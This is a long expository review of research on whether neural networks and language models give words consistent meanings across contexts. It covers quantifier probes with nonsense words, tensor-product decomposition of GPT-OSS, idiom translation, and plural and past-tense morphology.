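Goodwin and colleagues trained four kinds of network from scratch. Each encoded the premise and hypothesis as separate vectors, and a final stage compared the vectors to classify the relation between the sentences. Two of the networks, a bidirectional GRU and InferSent, processed each sentence word by word in both directions. The self-attentive network did the same and then took weighted averages over the words, while the convolutional network combined neighbouring words in stages.

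All four did well on new sentence pairs made of familiar words. Their average accuracy was between 93% and 96% after either training set, and it hardly varied from block to block.

### Three probes

The first probe changes one familiar word. It starts from a pair with invented words that the network has already classified correctly, such as "all blickets wug" and "all blockets wug". Blockets are a kind of blicket, so the premise entails the hypothesis. Replacing the first "all" with "some" reverses the entailment, so a network can't pass by ignoring the replacement.

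Every network did much worse on at least some of these changes than it had with familiar words. The errors also depended on irrelevant details. For example, when removing the phrase after a noun changed the relation between premise and hypothesis from negation to cover, the self-attentive network was always right if the phrase was removed from the premise, but only 87% of the time if it was removed from the hypothesis.

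Goodwin and colleagues reasoned that a correct first answer shows that the network has given the new nouns suitable meanings, so a later mistake must come from how the familiar word interacts with them. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the networks were never trained on the fact that blockets are a kind of blicket, so some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. A network that guessed correctly the first time may get the changed sentence wrong even if the meaning of "some" has not changed.

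The second probe avoids this problem by using the same noun and verb in both sentences, as in "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug". The answer then depends only on the familiar words. Accuracy was close to 100% for independence but usually lower for the other relations, and the worst failures were on negation. The table gives the average accuracy on negation across the 20 test blocks, with the standard deviation between blocks in brackets.

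| Network | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional GRU | 56% (20) | 84% (12) |
| Convolutional | 73% (11) | 74% (18) |
| Self-attentive | 24% (11) | 80% (17) |
| InferSent | 91% (11) | 86% (14) |

The self-attentive network's 24% can't be compared directly with its 93% on familiar words, because the two figures cover different mixtures of problems. Two sentences in this language are strict contradictions only if their nouns and verbs match. "All pigs sleep" and "some mammals don't sleep", for instance, can both be true. Goodwin and colleagues sampled every combination of two nouns and two verbs within a block, and both the nouns and the verbs match in only one combination out of 36. A network could get all of those wrong and still score 97% overall. The 24% should instead be compared with accuracy on contradictions among familiar words, which can't be worked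 out from the overall figure. Part of the failure may therefore be difficulty with contradictions in general. The near-perfect scores on independence may also mean little if the networks tended to give that answer when unsure.

The third probe swaps the premise and the hypothesis. If "all blickets wug" followed by "all red blickets wug" is a forward entailment, the reverse order must be a reverse entailment. The other five relations stay the same when the sentences change places. Goodwin and colleagues took pairs that a network had classified correctly and checked whether it also classified them correctly in the opposite order.

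For negation, the networks were right between 57% and 67% of the time after the small training set, and between 66% and 84% after the large one. The standard deviations between blocks ranged from 24 to 38 points, so a network could be almost perfectly consistent with one set of nonsense words and do very badly with another. Every network scored 100% for equivalence, but that would be easy if the two sentences were identical, since swapping them would have changed nothing.

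### Why more data helped only partly

The 20 test blocks contained the same logical problems and differed only in the arbitrary vectors that stood for their nouns and verbs, so "All blickets wug" and "all daxes fep" should be equally easy. The variation between blocks is therefore better evidence of unsystematic behaviour than the averages, because it can't come from some relations being harder than others.

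Nine times as much training greatly improved the self-attentive network and the GRU on the second probe. It made no real difference to the convolutional network, and InferSent's average fell slightly. In all four models, accuracy on negation still varied between blocks by 12 to 18 points.

One explanation is the same as for "mo stone". The large training set contained 1,110 nouns, and "all" meant the same thing with each of them. That fits both the rule that "all" never changes and the rule that "all" has its usual meaning with those 1,110 nouns and some other meaning elsewhere. A learner with a strong bias toward systematicity would never seriously consider the second rule, and might have needed only a few blocks. On this reading, the networks needed more data because their bias was weak, and still fell short because no amount of such data can rule out the second rule.

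More data also gave the networks more contradictions to learn from and more practice with a wide variety of word vectors. Either could have caused the improvement, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks were gradually learning that "all" is constant.

### Was it a bias toward context?

Goodwin and colleagues concluded that the networks lacked a strong enough bias to learn systematic representations of quantifiers. The experiment shows that plenty of evidence that "all" has a constant meaning did not make the networks use it reliably with new words. But the networks may have failed because they mishandled "blicket", not because they changed the meaning of "all".

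All the words began as random vectors drawn from the same distribution, but training adjusted only the vectors for the familiar words. A person who meets "blicket" can tell from its position that it is a noun and can recognise it when it comes up again. These networks had to do something similar with a vector unlike any they had been trained on. When they compressed each sentence, they had to preserve that vector well enough for the final stage to detect that both sentences were about blickets.

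Goodwin and colleagues anticipated the objection and compared the new words' vectors with the trained ones. The two sets overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and the networks didn't do noticeably better on new words whose vectors were closer to the trained ones. The lengths of the vectors didn't differ significantly either. These checks make it unlikely that the new words were highly abnormal inputs.

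Their last check is less helpful. They report that the cosine similarity between trained and new vectors averaged 0.999, with a standard deviation of 0.058. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It can't exceed 1, so values averaging 0.999 can't have a standard deviation that large. The figure is almost certainly cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. That would mean the new vectors were on average at right angles to the trained ones. Random vectors of about 300 numbers give this result when compared with any fixed vector. The check would have come out the same however much training had changed the vectors for familiar words, so it can't show that the two sets were alike.

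No people took the test. English speakers would surely see that "all blickets wug" contradicts "some blickets don't wug". But the networks had to distinguish negation from alternation and cover, and many untrained adults might score well below 100% on that. People's accuracy seems less likely to vary much from one set of nonsense words to the next. That variation would have been the most useful thing to measure in a human comparison.

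The networks were also very different from current language models. None was a transformer, and none had been trained on any ordinary text. A language model's training data includes "all" beside many different nouns, many of them rare, and new names and coinages appear throughout its training. It also splits most unfamiliar words into pieces that it has already been trained on, so "blicket" would not be represented by an untrained random vector.

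### Logical inference in language models

This would make the second probe fairer for a language model than for the networks of 2020, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the probe on a recent model. The closest recent evidence uses real words. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small model with public weights, six tasks, including syllogisms. One problem gave the premises "no polite agents are painters" and "all gamblers are painters", and the model had to pick the first valid conclusion from a list of four. The answer is that no gamblers are polite agents.

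Knowledge of gamblers and painters is no help here, so the model has to rely on "no" and "all", much as it would with blickets. It got 76% of the syllogisms right, which was its lowest score on the six tasks but far better than picking one of the four at random. We can't tell from the score alone whether the meaning of "all" changed with the nouns or whether the model understood both premises and drew the wrong conclusion. People find many syllogisms hard too. Also, a small open model isn't a good guide to what the strongest current models can do.

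Research on how language models process patterns gives some reason to expect them to be more consistent than Goodwin and colleagues found. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* traces abstract reasoning to three groups of attention heads, the query-and-key mechanisms that run side by side in each layer. Heads in the early layers replace the input words with abstract variables, based on how the words relate to one another. Given "dax fep dax", for example, they might record only that the first and third words match. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers turn it back into a word. A mechanism like this would let a model recognise that two sentences share a noun, whatever the noun is, as the second probe requires. It is unclear whether models use it for quantifiers.

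### Adjectives and nouns

Adjectives are a harder case than quantifiers because a systematic learner has to take into account the nouns they modify. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. "Small", like "good", can still have one constant meaning, roughly "small for a thing of that kind".

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, March 2026) tested such inferences in 12 models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Each family included a basic model, a version with extra training in following instructions, and a larger model. In one task, the models had to judge whether a sentence stays true without its adjective. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief. Another task used inferences like those about the car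 and the elephant.

The scores were erratic. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the basic Llama 2 model scored 78 on the first task, and the version with instruction training scored 18. On the second task, all 12 models scored between 33 and 43. Dhar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the models' hidden vectors. It did better than chance across models and layers, and usually did best in the middle layers. The models' size and extra training made little difference. They conclude that the models reliably represent the relevant information but don't reliably use it.

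Many of the scores probably have little to do with adjectives. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 33.33 if that answer were right half the time, and 78.49 if it were right about 85% of the time. Several models therefore seem to have given one answer throughout. Llama 2's score may have collapsed only because it stopped giving the more common answer.

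The evidence from the hidden vectors is also limited. As Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The classifier might also succeed on the second task by recognising the adjective alone, without detecting any combined meaning, since "red" carries over from cars to vehicles and "small" doesn't carry over from elephants to animals. The study gives reason not to rely on a single kind of test, but it settles little about how consistently even these older models interpret adjectives.

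### Who did what to whom

Sentence roles test a different kind of consistency. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words with the roles swapped. "The author was saved by the lawyer" looks less like the first sentence but means the same thing.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote 94 sentences of this kind, each with several variants. They measured how similar the vectors for each pair of sentences were in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, four models trained only to predict words, and asked 120 students to rate the similarity of the same pairs. The students' ratings reflected whether the same person did the saving in both sentences. The models' vectors instead reflected whether the sentences had the same grammatical form. Yet some attention heads tracked the roles well in both active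 and passive sentences. So the models did encode who saved whom, but this affected their overall vectors less than it affected people's judgements.

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) compared language models with brain-imaging data from people reading and found a similar gap. (James Fodor is not the philosopher who wrote with Pylyshyn.) *eLife* published a revised version in May 2026, and Dolan (2026) reported on the work that November in *Human brains track who did what to whom*.

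The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of the other sentences added or replaced a word, while others exchanged the nouns' roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers recruited 39 people and kept data from 30, who read every sentence four times in a scanner. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were and how similar the sentences were according to each model. A model fits the brain well if the sentences it represents as similar also produce similar brain activity.

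Every model correlated positively with the brain across all 5,778 sentence pairs, which isn't surprising because most pairs had quite different words. The 918 pairs within sets were a better test because their sentences shared most of their vocabulary. For these pairs, the table shows each model's correlation with the brain's language areas and with similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

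| Model | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the concepts in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers did better than the model that ignored word order, but worse than the one with a separate vector for each role. Like the average of word vectors, they treated sentences with exchanged roles as too similar.

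This doesn't show that language models misunderstand such sentences. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than those of any model in the table. The model with separate vectors for each role also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. People's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data on the 918 pairs, so a model could match the scans poorly and still understand the sentences. Fodor and colleagues say that transformers do represent roles, and conclude only that transformers don't combine roles and word meanings into one representation of the sentence in the way the brain does.

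The comparison also provides little evidence about mechanisms. *No country for old linguists* (Murphy, 2026) argues that a resemblance between models and brains can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one, so researchers shouldn't infer shared computational principles from it. A lack of resemblance calls for similar caution, especially when the measurements are as noisy as brain scans.

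Neither study supports Goodwin and colleagues' concern that a word's neighbours influence its meaning too much. In both studies, swapping the roles of two words changed the vector for the whole sentence too little.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues went further than looking for information about roles inside a network. They tested whether a symbolic formula could take the place of the network's own representations. The formula is the tensor product that Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, with an extra step that stretches and shifts the result:

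E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The vector fᵢ represents a filler, such as a word, a letter or a number, and rᵢ represents its role. As in the example of John and Mary, ⊗ binds the two into a grid of products and Σ adds up the grids. W and b stretch and shift the sum. The method, called DISCOVER, has four steps.

1. Take a trained network and record the vectors it produces for many inputs.
2. Decide what the fillers and roles might be. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" could fill the role of subject, "chase" that of verb and "dogs" that of object.
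3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vectors.
4. For fresh inputs, put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers.

The fourth step can easily fail, because the formula is very rigid. If the roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for lists of letters must obey

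E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

The formula is systematic by construction, because it requires that changing the first letter from Q to V make the same difference whatever comes after it. If a network gave Q one meaning before M and a quite different one before S, and its answers depended on that difference, the formula could not replace the network's vectors.

McCoy and colleagues first tested networks that had learnt to reverse lists of up to six letters. The formula's vectors produced the right output at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. The formula did very badly when every letter had the same role, which meant it recorded which letters were present but not their order. They then extended the test to four kinds of network and three tasks, and the version that counted positions from both ends averaged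 at least 97% in every case.

For language models, the fullest test used GPT-OSS. Besides the syllogisms, its tasks were arithmetic, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with the formula's in all 25 layers, for every part of the problem except wording that never varied. In the version that worked best, each word's vector combined the word with everything before it, and each role described a position relevant to the task, such as an adjective describing the object. With these replacements, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks.

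They also edited individual parts of the model's representations. For "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's term for "polite" describing the object and added the term for "polite" describing the subject. The model then rewrote the sentence as though the input had been "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. This is stronger evidence than a classifier can give, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the structure they had found.

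The formula might still have stored "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues refitted it without examples of certain words in certain roles, then tested it on those combinations. Suppose a sentence has three words in roles they never had in the fitting examples. If the network stored each combination separately, one could only guess which word had which role, with a one-in-six chance of getting all three right. The formula did considerably better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The model must therefore have represented "scientist" in much the same way in both roles.

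### What the formula leaves open

These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can give words consistent meanings across contexts. They are relevant even to "all", because the quantifiers varied between syllogisms and the formula had to represent them too. The formula gave "all" the same vector whichever nouns followed, and the model solved about as many syllogisms as before. If the nouns had been distorting the meaning of "all", a constant vector should have corrected some of the errors. It apparently corrected few, or introduced about as many as it corrected, which suggests that most of the errors had another source.

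The formula fits only approximately, though. In another test, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a whole sentence from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. For complicated sentences, it succeeded 71% of the time with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% with the formula's version of those vectors. They think that the language model contains a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. They conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbolic systems. They acknowledge that some of what they call noise could be useful sensitivity to context.

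The same test gives a reason why Denning and colleagues found that similarity followed grammatical form. A formula based on word order fitted the vectors at the full stop much better than one based on grammatical relations. But when GPT-OSS had to rewrite sentences, the edits worked only if they respected grammatical structure. The kind of structure researchers find seems to depend on where in a model they look and what the model is doing.

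The formula is also limited as evidence about context. McCoy and colleagues fitted it separately to each task and each layer, so it doesn't show that a word contributes the same thing in a syllogism as in ordinary prose. Their sentences came from templates full of job titles and simple verbs, with no words like "date" or "bat" whose meaning depended on the rest of the sentence. The experiment therefore tested only whether models can keep a word's contribution constant when the context gives no reason to change it.

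The other gap concerns new words. McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations when fitting the formula, but the language models' training data probably included every word in every role. Earlier studies had found that networks often fail on combinations that are missing from their training data. In a 2020 study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

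McCoy and colleagues suggest how a network could have orderly representations and still fail in this way. Their example is word2vec, an older system that learns a separate vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly have a regular structure, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But if the training text had never mentioned queens, nothing would have moved the vector for "queen" into its proper place. Because the order comes from training on each word, it needn't extend to words missing from the training text. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, found that order and generalisation are nevertheless correlated in small transformers. When they added varying amounts of noise to the training data, a measure of how inconsistently the networks combined words accounted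 for 73% of the variation in the networks' accuracy on new combinations.

This could reconcile the results from 2020 with those from 2026. The networks that Goodwin and colleagues tested may have represented "all" quite consistently across the nouns they knew, but failed with "blicket" because training had never given it a representation that fit with those of the known nouns. There is now good evidence that familiar words contribute fairly consistently to simple sentences in large language models, and no good evidence that context changes the meaning of "all" too much in these models. An afternoon of testing a current model could show whether this consistency extends to new words like "blicket", provided that some people took the same test.

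## Do neural networks also apply rules where they should not?

A child who says "goed" has overgeneralised, which means applying a rule to an exception. A translation program does the same when it translates "kick the bucket" literally into Dutch. Neural networks often make this mistake, including some that also change how they translate ordinary words for no good reason. If those networks let context change meanings too easily, they should seldom overgeneralise, because they would readily treat any combination of words as a special case.

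### Planting exceptions in a regular language

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) taught three kinds of network an artificial language whose sentences are instructions for editing strings of letters. "Echo" repeats the last letter of a string, "reverse" puts its letters in the opposite order, and "remove_first" deletes the first of two strings. To follow "echo remove_first A, B C", a network has to delete A, leaving B C, and then repeat the last letter, giving B C C.

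Hupkes and colleagues added exceptions to a perfectly regular language. They picked four pairs of functions and gave each pair a new meaning when its two functions occurred together. For example, the answer to "echo remove_first A, B C" changed from B C C to A B C. Both words kept their usual meanings everywhere else, so the pair behaved like an idiom. The pair never appeared in the training data with its regular meaning, so a network that answered B C C must have extended the rule from other instructions.

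All three networks applied the regular rule to exceptions early in training. In the main experiment, exceptions made up 0.1% of the uses of the rarer function in each pair. The share of exceptions treated this way peaked at 68% for the recurrent network (which reads a sentence one symbol at a time), 79% for the convolutional network and 88% for the transformer. The convolutional network and the transformer then gradually switched to the answers planted for the exceptions. The recurrent network often stopped following the rule but gave answers that fitted neither the rule nor the exception.

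How much the networks overgeneralised depended heavily on how frequent the exceptions were. When exceptions made up 0.5% of uses, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the recurrent network and the transformer were still applying the rule to the exceptions when training ended, and the convolutional network had learnt only some of them.

Hupkes and colleagues take early overgeneralisation as evidence that a network has learnt the rule, just as linguists do with "goed", so it isn't a fault in itself. But the same networks also failed to apply rules where they should have. A typical failure was to solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the second instruction is only the last step of the first. The training strings had at most five letters, and the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero on strings of six. When Hupkes and colleagues made the networks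 carry out each instruction one step at a time, the final answer matched the network's original answer only 46% to 59% of the time.

### Two kinds of error in the same translation systems

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes looked for both kinds of error in transformers they trained on ordinary text to translate English into Dutch. The training sets had about 1 million, 8.6 million or 69 million pairs of sentences. A sentence can have many correct translations, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They changed one part of the input and checked whether the translation of the rest stayed the same.

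One test replaced a noun and allowed the two translations to differ only in that word and its article. Another joined two sentences with "and", changed the first and compared the translations of the second. A third exchanged British and American words for the same thing, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". The table gives the percentage of consistent translations for each amount of training data.

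| What changed | 1 million | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject noun of a short, simple sentence | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| The subject noun of a longer, more complex sentence | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| One noun in the sentence before "and" | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| The whole sentence before "and" | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| A British word for an American one, or the reverse | 37% | 52% | 63% |

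The last three rows are for real sentences. Even with the most training data, changing the first sentence changed the networks' translation of the second more than half the time. Some changes were bizarre. In "the child admires the king that eats the donut", the networks occasionally translated "donut" as "ezel", which is Dutch for donkey.

Many other changes in translation did no harm. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests that replaced nouns or whole sentences, 40% of the changes involved an error in one of the two translations. Another 38% were rephrasings in which neither version was better, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% were formatting differences. The consistency scores therefore make the networks look worse than they were, especially those trained on the most data, which rephrased more and made fewer errors. But the errors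 do fit Goodwin and colleagues' worry about networks, since an irrelevant change elsewhere in the input triggered them.

These networks made the opposite error with idioms. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes chose 20 English idioms that occurred at least 200 times in the full data and whose Dutch translations were seldom literal. They then checked the networks' translations for words that would indicate a literal reading. For example, the Dutch for "by heart" is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head", so a translation containing "hart" (heart) counted as an overgeneralisation.

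Early in training, the networks produced little more than strings of common Dutch words. Then they translated the idioms literally, and finally they began to learn the correct translations. On real sentences, each idiom's peak rate of literal translation averaged 68% for the networks with the most data and 69% for those with the least. By the end of training, though, the networks with more data produced fewer literal translations.

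The networks also translated idioms literally more often in artificial sentences than in real ones. When ten random words surrounded the idiom, the networks translated nearly every idiom literally, even "out of the blue", which they seldom got wrong in real sentences by the end of training. So they hadn't simply stored each idiom as one long word.

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes conclude that the networks could process phrases both locally and globally, but didn't always do so in the right places. The effect of extra data supports this, because it made the networks more consistent with ordinary phrases and also less literal with idioms. If their only fault had been relying too much on context, correcting it should have made them more literal with idioms. The dependence on data is still a weakness, since a learner that builds meanings from parts should need few examples.

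### Idioms in seven languages

Those 20 idioms were all fairly common. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) tested a much wider range on existing transformers that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. They used about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms. Annotators had already marked each use as figurative or literal; "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over" is a literal use. A translation counted as word for word if it literally translated any of the idiom's key words, mostly nouns, and as a paraphrase otherwise.

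The networks translated 76% to 82% of the figurative idioms word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% of literal uses of the same phrases. They distinguished between the two, but not by much. In Dutch, for example, they paraphrased 20% of figurative uses and 5% of literal ones.

Some of the word-for-word translations were probably correct, because languages share idioms. Dutch speakers also say "hand in hand". One speaker of each language checked 350 labels for whether the translation was literal, but not for whether it was wrong. The share of idioms that the networks translated too literally is therefore probably somewhat lower than 76% to 82%.

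Dankers, Lucas and Titov then compared how the networks processed idioms they paraphrased and literal phrases they translated word for word, and found three differences in attention. A translation transformer has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation using the encoder's output.

1. In the encoder, the words of a paraphrased idiom attended more to one another.
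2. The same words attended less to the rest of the sentence.
3. The decoder attended less to the idiom's noun while translating it, and more to the marker at the end of the English sentence, which provides little information.

This suggests that the encoder groups the idiom into a unit and the decoder then relies mostly on what it has learned about the target language to translate it. The second difference is surprising, because the rest of the sentence often shows whether a phrase is an idiom.

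In a further experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the encoder's vectors whether the network would paraphrase an idiom, then removed the information the classifiers had used. This turned 27% to 40% of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations, depending on the language. The German version of "has broken new ground", for example, changed from a phrase about new paths to one about a new floor. But removing information about how common the idiom's words were changed 27% to 34% of the paraphrases in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily the networks fell back on literal translation than of how they recognised idioms.

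### Large language models and the reverse mistake

Large language models have since become much better at translating idioms, though progress has been uneven. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou et al., 2025) checked 900 translations from nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. The systems' errors included literal translations, but also partial, missing and incorrect ones. Literal translation is still the main problem in some language varieties with less written text. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti et al., 2026) annotated 100 translations by GPT-4.1 of figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. It marked 43 as too literal, while the next most common error, a shift in meaning, occurred seven times.

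The programs that grade translations have improved less. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, gave 21 such systems an English sentence with either a literal or an idiomatic translation. The idiomatic French translation of "when pigs fly", for instance, refers to hens having teeth. Most systems gave the literal versions higher scores. Larger and newer ones did so less, but only three consistently scored the idiomatic versions higher. Researchers use such scores to choose between candidate translations, so a grader that favours literal wording could worsen the output of a good translation system.

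When asked to understand an idiom rather than translate it, the strongest models now make the opposite mistake. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Most could also be read literally, and native speakers wrote sentences for both uses. The models had to choose the phrase's meaning from four options, two figurative and two literal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text, were Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

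| Model | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 86.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 94.8% | 52.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% | 35.7% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini knew nearly all the idioms in the high-resource languages, but apparently tended to read them as idioms even when they were meant literally. In the low-resource languages, where they knew fewer idioms, they did better on literal uses. Mixtral, an older and weaker model, still made the old mistake of reading idioms literally in the low-resource languages. In the high-resource languages, two Qwen models did poorly on everything. Among the other seven models, the four best on figurative uses were also the four worst on literal ones.

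The size of the reversal is uncertain. The question was "What does the phrase [IDIOM] mean?", which invites a dictionary definition. Almost half of the idioms in the high-resource languages were also Chinese. A literal use of a fixed idiom can be so contrived that people might misread it too, and Almheiri and colleagues don't give human scores that would settle this.

The models did make some use of context, averaging 59% accuracy when the idiom appeared in a conversation and 54% when it appeared in a single sentence. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) also found that adding a sentence of context improved accuracy for every model and language tested. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a language model's early layers retrieve the figurative reading, and later layers use context to choose between that and the literal one. If the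 second step were too weak, a model would behave like GPT-5.2 and give the whole phrase one fixed meaning regardless of the rest of the sentence.

### Past tenses and plurals

Researchers were arguing about rules and exceptions in networks long before any network could translate. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) recount in *Inflecting when there's no majority* how the argument began with English verbs. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learnt to produce regular and irregular past tenses, and suggested that speakers might not need rules either. Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that the network made many errors, and that any network without symbols would have the same problems. Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell showed that a modern network produced the past tense of new verbs almost perfectly. It made mistakes that people also make, such as "throwed", whereas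 the 1986 network had produced forms that no learner uses. Corkery and colleagues then found that the modern network's answers for invented verbs didn't closely match people's.

English verbs are a poor test of whether a network has learnt a rule, because "-ed" is both the regular ending and by far the most common one. A network that always used the most common ending would look as if it knew the rule. German plurals are a better test because the regular ending is not the most common one. German has five main plural endings (counting no ending as one), and none of them covers a majority of nouns. Only about 4% of nouns take "-s", but German speakers readily add it to surnames, abbreviations and words borrowed from other languages.

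McCurdy and colleagues asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half rhymed with real nouns, as "Bral" rhymes with "Fall", and half had unusual sounds, such as "Plaupf". The table shows how often people used the four most common endings.

| Ending | Nouns that rhyme with real ones | Nouns with unusual sounds |
|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| -en or -n | 25.0% | 34.7% |
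| -er | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| -s | 4.2% | 6.4% |

People's answers varied a great deal. For nouns with unusual sounds, they used "-er" less and "-en" and "-s" more, which suggests that these two endings can serve as defaults when a noun resembles nothing familiar. A network of Kirov and Cotterell's design learnt to favour "-e", as the speakers did, but it overused this most common pattern, and its answers varied less than theirs. It also underused the rarer "-en" and "-s" on the unusual nouns, where people treat these endings as rules.

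Networks can also learn an irregular pattern but extend it to new words differently from people. In Spanish verbs such as "poner" (to put), the "I" form, "pongo", shares its irregular stem with all the subjunctive forms, such as "ponga", while the other present-tense forms have a regular stem. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five designs of small transformer on real verbs, then tested them on invented verbs that 107 Spanish speakers had completed in an earlier experiment. The speakers extended the irregular stem more readily to the "I" form than to the subjunctive, whereas the three designs that had learnt the pattern best in real verbs extended it more readily to the subjunctive.

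These transformers had no lasting preference for regular verbs. When 90% of the training verbs were irregular, the networks got only 24% to 29% of regular verb forms right. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues conclude that frequency influenced the networks more than regularity did. But people might do the same with such input. The networks learnt from 232 verbs, about 23 of them regular. By Yang's formula, a rule for 232 verbs can have up to 42 exceptions, so a human learner could reasonably take the "irregular" pattern as the rule and the regular verbs as its exceptions.

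Language models can learn such patterns from examples in their input, without further training. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gave GPT-4o the nine-noun invented language that Schuler, Yang and Newport had used to test that formula. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o applied the regular plural marker in the test.

| Learner | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
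|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o regularised less than adults did in both languages, so here it applied the rule too little. Like the children, it was much more likely to apply the marker when most nouns were regular.

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared models with people on the plurals of 30 invented words in each of several languages. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is, which suggests that they need a lot of text to learn even simple endings. The researchers made the words by changing the first consonant of real ones, so a model could get a plural right by copying the real word's plural ending. The results therefore don't show that the models learn rules.

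### Rule or analogy?

A learner who works by analogy doesn't need a rule. Many people give "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", presumably because "spling" sounds like "sing" and "ring". In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also work by analogy, using the suffixes "-ity" and "-ness", which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

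They invented 50 adjectives of each kind and tested which noun GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public, preferred for each. They then trained two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. One learns rules and scores each for reliability, while the other compares a new adjective with stored words that sound like it. Each model had two versions, one counting each distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence.

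The models can disagree, as they do on the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule models predict "-ity" because adding it is their most reliable rule for adjectives in "-tive". The analogy model that counts words also predicts "-ity", because 88 nouns formed from adjectives in "-lative" end in "-ity" and only 27 end in "-ness". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the analogy model that counts occurrences predicts "pepulativeness". GPT-J also predicts "pepulativeness".

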